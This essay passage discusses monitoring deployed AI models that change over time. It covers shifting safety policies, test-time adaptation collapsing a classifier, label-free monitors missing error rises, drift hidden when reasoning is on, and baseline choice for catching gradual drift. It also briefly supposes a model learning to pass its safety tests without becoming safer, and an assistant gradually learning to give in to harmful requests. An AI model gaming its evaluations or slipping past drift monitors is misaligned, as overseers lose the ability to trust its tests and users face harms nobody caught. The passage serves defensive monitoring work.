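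The safety standard itself can change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, notes that ideas of desirable behaviour change with policies and norms and are sometimes contested. A company that changes its policy on medical advice therefore has to give its checkers and its judge the new rules and re-score the old baseline under them. Otherwise, the monitor will register the change of policy as a change in the model.

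### Systems that keep learning in use

So far the model has stayed the same while its inputs or the right answers changed. Some systems also update their own parameters on the inputs they receive, usually to keep up with a shift. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) shows how these updates can make a model worse. One method, TENT, adjusts an image classifier to make its predictions more confident. When the researchers made the updates too large, the classifier soon gave every image the same label.

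Their monitor detected this collapse without new labels. It treats the model's uncertainty as a sign of error. After each update, it resets its threshold by running the new version on old labelled images. The reset matters because a method like TENT lowers uncertainty whether or not the answers improve. The monitor still assumes that uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones about as well on new data as on old, and developers can verify this only with new labels. In the image experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where the model did not adapt, a label-free monitor of this type never raised an alarm, even though the error rate crossed the limit.

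The parameters of widely used large language models have mostly stayed fixed between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) said in January that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. Smaller systems are moving in that direction. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory, whose clients include Harvey, automatically retrains customers' models on feedback from use. Harvey uses it for contract analysis. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model that edited its own parameters and improved its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

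A test run before release describes only the version tested. The Oxford essay gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant may gradually learn to give in to objections, including those from people who want to do harm. The original test of its refusals would then no longer apply, even though nobody had attacked the assistant.

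Developers can repeat the test after each update, but they may miss a change if they use only the default settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice with different shares of subtly harmful examples. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice gave answers that looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the models' behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who turned reasoning off to save money would therefore expose a change that a test with reasoning on had missed.

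Kaplan first compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, to measure how much scores vary by chance. An imperfect judge can still reveal a change if it makes the same mistakes before and after, but not if the change involves only behavior the judge can't detect.

The Oxford essay suggests setting a limit on how far a model may drift from its tested state and evaluating the model again if it exceeds that limit. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines one such limit mathematically, but reports that measuring it during training takes a lot of computation because it requires safety tests in several directions around the model's current parameters.

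Whether developers detect a gradual shift also depends on which version they compare each update with. Suppose each weekly update raises the share of harmful requests that a model misses by 0.1 percentage points, and a rise of more than 0.5 points triggers a new evaluation. Comparing each update with the previous one would never trigger an evaluation, although the miss rate would rise by 5.2 points in a year. Comparing each update with the version first released would trigger one in the sixth week.

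If a model is tested frequently and also learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Developers would need to keep test conversations out of the data used to update the model, and replace the questions regularly in case some conversations are included anyway.
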